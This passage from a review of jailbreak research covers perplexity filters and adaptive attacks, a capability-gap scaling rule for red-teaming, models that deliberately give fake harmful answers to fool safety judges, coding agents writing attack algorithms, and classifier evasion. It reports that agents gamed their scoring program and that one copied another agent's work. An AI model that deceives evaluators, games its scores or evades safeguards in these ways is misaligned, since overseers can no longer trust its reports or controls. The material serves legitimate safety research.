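| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples closed the gap, even for requests that the model had not seen in training, but the model then refused many more legitimate requests. The mildest version compares well with Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and still failed on 27% of the harmful ones. The authors expect that more data would improve the balance further. Since any developer can add such examples, the 2024 success rates are weak evidence of whether the same rewording works on today's models.

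The experiment is more informative about safety training itself. Other researchers had found that models trained to refuse in English also refuse in other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that a model has similar internal representations of the same request in two languages, so a refusal learned in one carries over to the other. The past and the present mean different things, so the model has to represent them differently, and the refusal may not carry over. They did not examine the models' internals to check this. If they are right, a developer can't judge whether the training covers a variation by how trivial it looks to a person. They suggest checking what the model writes instead, since recognising a harmful answer seems easier than anticipating every question that could lead to one.

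### Whether a filter would catch the attacks

Unlike past-tense questions, the text that random search and GCG produce looks like gibberish, so one simple defence is to reject any message that looks that way. Researchers had proposed this in 2023, using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. In a paper on baseline defences that year, Geiping and his co-authors tested attacks designed to get past such a filter, and the attacks had little success.

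Two years later, Geiping's group came to a different conclusion. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that the earlier result had created a false sense of security because the attacks tested were weak. They also wanted a fair way to compare attacks, since some researchers had prioritized readability and others speed or success rate, and perplexity scores from different language models are hard to compare.

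So they dispensed with neural networks and counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, so these pairs are 2-grams, or bigrams. The probability that token *b* follows token *a* is simply

P(*b* | *a*) = C(*a*, *b*) / C(*a*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(*a*) the number of times *a* occurs. They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair that never occurs still gets a tiny probability. A stretch of eight tokens, *w*₁ to *w*₈, contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

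PPL = [1/P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × 1/P(*w*₃ | *w*₂) × … × 1/P(*w*₈ | *w*₇)]^(1/7).

The filter scores each stretch of eight tokens by taking the geometric mean of how unlikely its token pairs are. A message passes if every stretch scores below 38,276, a threshold the authors chose so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

Suppose, with invented counts, that "hotel" occurs 10 million times, followed by "room" 500,000 times and never by "nebula". The probability that "room" follows "hotel" is then 1 in 20. Adding one to the count for "hotel nebula" gives "nebula" a probability of about 1 in 10 million. Eight tokens made up entirely of pairs as common as "hotel room" have a perplexity of 20 and pass the filter easily, but if the pairs are all as rare as "hotel nebula", the perplexity is about 10 million and the filter rejects them.

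A mixture of three common pairs and four rare ones has a perplexity of about 36,000, just low enough to pass. A fifth rare pair raises it to about 235,000. The filter is very lenient. If all of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely at every step, any text would have a perplexity of about 32,000 and would still pass.

#### What happened to the attacks

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open-weight models with between one and 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. They ran each attack without the filter, then checked how many of its successful prompts would have passed, and finally adapted the attack so that it searched only among texts that pass. PAIR and AutoDAN use a second language model to write or vary the prompt, and BEAST builds its text from words that the target model itself finds likely. All three aim for readable text from the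 start. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The objection is correct when the attacker doesn't know about the filter, which then stops random search completely and GCG almost completely. But the filter does little against an attacker who knows about it. Random search adapted to the filter was still more than four times as successful as any of the attacks designed to be readable.

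The team's first adaptations of random search were weaker than the final one, which they settled on after discussing it with the attack's original authors, including Andriushchenko. If they had stopped at the first version, they would have overestimated the filter's effectiveness.

The filter helps a little by ruling out some texts the search would otherwise use, and the effect varies by model. Success on Llama-2 7B fell from 82% to 63%, because the unrestricted attack had relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens, which the filter penalizes heavily. On Llama-3.1 8B, success fell only from 97% to 96%, because the attack was already using more common pairs. The authors suspect that Meta had trained the newer model to resist gibberish, which would have pushed the search towards more natural text even without the filter.

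The adapted text is still hardly natural. In the attacks on Llama-2 7B, its median perplexity fell from 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. It changed from a jumble of symbols and foreign fragments to a jumble of everyday words, which a person would still notice. The filter uses only pairs of neighbouring tokens. The authors found that counting longer runs made it worse, because many normal runs of three or more tokens are missing from any collection of text.

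A stricter cut-off works better against attacks but rejects more ordinary text. When the team set it to reject 5% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2 7B. Even with the lenient cut-off, the filter rejected 29% of the 300 requests when the team translated them into German and 69% in Finnish, though none in Chinese. It blocked them because of their language, not their content, so a German company could hardly use it as it stands.

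The group also tested the older kind of filter, which uses the target model's own perplexity. On a sample of 50 requests to Llama-2 7B, the adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time against either filter, compared with 90% without one. Getting past the older filter took about four and a half times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues regard this as obscurity rather than robustness, since the attack still works for anyone with enough computing power. An operator might reasonably answer that making attacks require more computation still has some value.

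#### Why random search no longer reached 100%

Even without the filter, random search averaged 89% here, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported 100% on several of the same models. The conditions were harder here because the new threat model allowed only a single message and forbade prefilling or removing the system prompt. The target also always output its most probable next word, so an attack could not succeed through a lucky sample. The team also used different requests, its own version of the attack, and fewer checks with the judge during the attack.

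All ten models also received Llama-2's cautious system prompt, which mattered most for Gemma 7B. Random search had broken this model on every request in 2024, but now succeeded on only 46%. Gemma often began to comply, as the attack intended, and then immediately refused. It did this only with the cautious prompt.

Some of the difference may come from the judge, a version of Llama-2 13B trained for the purpose. Two of the authors labelled 2,000 answers by hand and found that this judge missed 18% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4% of the other answers. In the same check, Llama-3 70B, with the instructions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had given it in the past-tense study, missed 42% of the real jailbreaks, so the lower success rates it gave in that study may well be underestimates.

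## Whether stronger models are harder to jailbreak

In the tests of the text filter, random search jailbroke Llama-3.1 8B more often than the older, less capable Llama-2 7B. Two models are too few to show whether capability generally makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern across more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Geiping and Andriushchenko jointly supervised the study.

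The team used language models in place of human red-teamers and ran four published attacks, PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. In each, one model writes readable messages to persuade another to comply. The 22 attackers were all open-weight models, while the 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Safety-trained models usually refuse to help attack another model, so the researchers first removed the attackers' safety training with about 1,500 harmful examples. This hardly changed the attackers' general abilities, and it shows that safety training is easy to undo for someone who has the weights.

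Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests and needed to succeed only once per request. The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. Attackers' success rates rose almost linearly with their scores, while targets with higher scores resisted better. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that.

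### Predicting success from the gap

Panfilov and colleagues therefore modelled success as a function of the gap between the two scores. Their pooled rule is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score) and logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 0.89 to 0.99 counts as a bigger improvement than going from 0.20 to 0.30.

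If attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and the logit of the success rate is −0.79, or a success rate of about 31%. For an attacker at 0.6 and a target at 0.8, the logits are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98 and the rule gives a logit of −2.49, or about 8%. With the scores swapped, the success rate is about 71%. A model that was fairly safe from attacks by other models of its time can thus become vulnerable when someone releases a stronger open-weight model, even if the target hasn't changed.

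These percentages come from the pooled line and are a poor guide to any particular model. The paper also fits a separate line to each of 27 targets, and 22 of those lines give more than 31% at equal scores. The line for Qwen2.5 32B, a Chinese open-weight model, gives about 95%, while the one for Llama-2 7B gives less than 2%. All 27 lines slope the same way, so the trend is better supported than any exact rate. The individual fits are also weak for some of the strongest targets, explaining only about 30% of the variation in success against OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 80% for most Qwen2.5 models. However, the combined curve for the Qwen2.5 family predicted the results on closed models well.

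The three Llama-2 models and Llama-3 8B were much more robust than expected from their exam scores. According to the paper, Llama-2 also occasionally refuses harmless requests, and Meta seems to have trained Llama-3 8B against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend again. Safety training can evidently outweigh capability, which complicates the main result, because companies may have put more safety training into their newer and stronger models. The study did not measure the computing power spent on safety training, because developers rarely disclose it.

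#### The forecast for human red-teamers

The study also forecasts how often people will succeed in jailbreaking future models. It assigns a human red-teamer an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. Under the pooled rule, that person would succeed on about 11% of requests to a model scoring 0.95 and about 2% of requests to one scoring 0.98. The researchers conclude that manual red-teaming will become ineffective once models surpass human ability, and that automated attacks will have to replace it.

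The forecast assumes that an exam score captures what a red-teamer can do. People learn from one success and reuse the trick on other requests, but according to the paper, its four attacks do not. The past-tense attack also shows that a weak attacker with a good idea can do better than the forecast predicts. Rewording by GPT-3.5 Turbo was enough to defeat the far more capable GPT-4o, because two people had spotted a gap in GPT-4o's training.

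A model's success as an attacker correlated more closely with its exam scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasiveness is the reason and want developers to test models for it before release. The evidence is only suggestive, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, and passing a multiple-choice psychology exam doesn't show that a model is persuasive.

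### Answers that only sound harmful

Comparing weak and strong models also requires a judge that works equally well for both. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong. For example, the travel assistant from earlier might give the pupil an essay on the French Revolution full of invented dates, and a judge who didn't know the history would count it as a jailbreak.

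Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models harmful requests and explained that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once. Each model had to refuse, comply or only pretend to comply, and many leading models pretended. There was no obvious pattern, even within one company's range. xAI's Grok 3 almost never pretended, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. The researchers could not explain the differences by training method, whether a model reasons before answering, or a general tendency to lie. More capable models were not clearly more willing to pretend (the correlation was 0.21 across 41 models, which could be chance).

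In one experiment, researchers told models to write convincing but harmless fake answers, then showed them to eight judges. The fakes fooled all eight, including two built to assess whether an answer is usable as well as whether the model refused. Fakes from stronger models fooled the judges more often.

Suppose an attack on 100 requests gets 40 refusals, 20 correct harmful answers and 40 fakes. A judge that can't recognise the fakes reports an attack success rate of 60%, when the true rate is 20%. If a weaker model gives the same mixture but its fakes are clumsy, the judge may report a rate closer to 20%. The stronger model then looks easier to jailbreak, although the true rate is 20% for both.

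That error would weaken the trend in the capability-gap study, which used one of the fooled judges and still found low success rates on strong targets. It is a bigger problem for automated attacks that use a judge to choose between attempts. When the team instructed Qwen3 32B to answer harmful requests with fakes and attacked it with a version of GCG, the search selected texts that the judge rated successful, but 96% of the resulting answers were fakes according to a detector inside the model. A developer could use fake answers to waste attackers' time, but the team warns that this could also give the developer a false sense of security, and that a model encouraged to lie to criminals might start lying to other people.

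The experiments either gave models the option to pretend or told them to do so. They show that judges can be fooled, but they don't measure what share of the jailbreaks in published benchmarks are fake.

#### Looking inside the model

The detector was a linear probe, which computes a learned weighted sum of a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while writing. The team trained the probes on pairs in which a model stated the same fact under honest and dishonest instructions. On three open-weight models of about 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fake harmful answers and between 0.5% and 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests.

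Those two groups differ in topic as well as honesty, so a probe could do well just by detecting dangerous subjects. The researchers therefore tested the probes on maths problems rewritten with a harmful theme. A model that solves the plain version but gets the harmful one wrong has probably done so on purpose, and anyone can check the answer. The probes did less well on these problems. Their F1 score, which combines the share of lies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 0.75 for larger models but averaged 0.49 across all models. GPT-5 averaged 0.47 when it looked for lies in the models' written reasoning.

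The probes also appear to detect something the model uses. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe associates with dishonesty raised the share of harmful maths problems answered wrongly to 96%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 5%.

Detectors trained on one kind of lie may miss others. Anthropic collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and trained the same models to report whether they had lied. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for familiar kinds of lie, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 for unfamiliar ones. This method didn't use linear probes, so the result is a reason for caution about them, not a direct test of them. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside testers of a closed model don't have unless the company helps.

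### Attack algorithms written by coding agents

Capable models can help attackers without exchanging messages with the target, by writing software that searches for jailbreaks rather than writing the jailbreaks themselves. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov, Shilov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a library of 33 white-box attack algorithms, their past results and a program for scoring new ones. The agents then worked in a loop, reading the results, writing a new algorithm and testing it.

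In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 developed algorithms to make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B label harmful requests as safe. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open-weight classifier from OpenAI that companies can place around a chatbot to mark messages as safe or unsafe. Claude developed the algorithms on a single request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 new ones about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithm worked on 80% of them, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Another, independent run produced a quite different algorithm that worked on 75%, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky run.

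The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agents developed their algorithms by trying to make three unrelated models, about a tenth of that size, output random tokens, and never worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B itself. The best algorithms still succeeded against it in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. Algorithms from both Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 100%, so the result did not depend on one company's agent.

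Neither result is a complete attack on a chatbot. Fooling a classifier removes one obstacle, but the model behind it can still refuse. In the prompt-injection test, the attacker only had to make the model output a particular word. The algorithms also need the target's weights, and the authors do not regard them as a major jump in jailbreak strength.

#### Old ideas and inflated scores

The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings, and they seldom produced anything new. They relied heavily on the library of 33 methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG, the error it was trying to minimise stayed at 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library, even though it could search the internet in both cases. Panfilov and colleagues think a set-up that let agents run smaller experiments might produce more original work.

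The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the algorithms. After about 95 versions, Claude exceeded the permitted attack length and tried many random starting points to find a lucky one. The score on the practice request improved sharply, but performance on new requests did not. Within eight attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that satisfied the scoring program but was useless as a general attack. In another run, it found that a Claude agent was using the same computers, looked at that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers ruled out the shortcut and restarted the second run from a point before the copying. Tests on unseen requests revealed some of this behavior, but people still had to supervise the process.

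The authors argue that anyone proposing a defence should now have to show that it survives attacks developed in this way. Andriushchenko had used adaptive attacks in 2024 to argue for fitting the test to the model, but that took experts and time, and an agent reduces the need for both. The authors call this test a minimum, and it should not be treated as sufficient, because a defence that passes may only have outlasted agents that had a limited budget and mostly recombined old methods.

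### Persuasion and search

The capability-gap study suggests that strong models are becoming harder to jailbreak, while Claudini shows attacks improving even against hardened models. The two results concern different threats. An attacker who tries to persuade a model has to mislead it about what they want, and a more capable model is more likely to notice. An attacker with access to the weights can search for text that works. That text doesn't have to be convincing or even readable, and the attacker doesn't have to be smarter than the target.

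Llama-2 7B was among the models that resisted persuasion best for their capability, yet random search succeeded on most requests to it in Boreiko and colleagues' unfiltered tests. Greater size may also give some protection against search. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that GCG, a search attack, works less well on the larger Qwen2.5 models. But no finding comparable to the capability-gap rule exists for search attacks, and a company that publishes a model's weights should not expect the model's intelligence to prevent jailbreaks.

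Keeping a model's weights secret prevents only the most direct form of search for jailbreaks, because an attacker can still try many inputs and learn from the responses.

### Models behind several safeguards

Companies now add further protection to their strongest models, such as classifiers that monitor the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, including three models with such classifiers. The authors work at Anthropic, so this is the company's account of its own defences, although outside experts developed most of the jailbreaks.

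Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers when the team tried them on 25 harmful biology requests. Some elaborate ciphers did, but they made the model about a third worse at its task. One automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of requests and reduced the model's performance by less than 5%. It finds the attack text by trial and error, without access to the weights. The safeguards therefore stop most known jailbreaks, including many by experienced red-teamers, but not an attacker with the resources to run a long search.

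Independent results are similarly mixed. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break a range of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, as *Claudini* recounts. In the FAR.AI tests mentioned earlier, two leading models resisted the attacks and two others did not, so capability alone probably does not explain the difference. The service around a model can also have weaknesses. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had handled their models' hidden reasoning insecurely. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly before publishing.

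When a jailbreak does work, a stronger model is more useful to the attacker. Zhu and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks reduced the Claude models' performance on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its performance on average, often because it could not decode the ciphers used in the jailbreaks, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 8%. The loss may be greater on longer practical tasks. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training, a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance on an agent task by 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.
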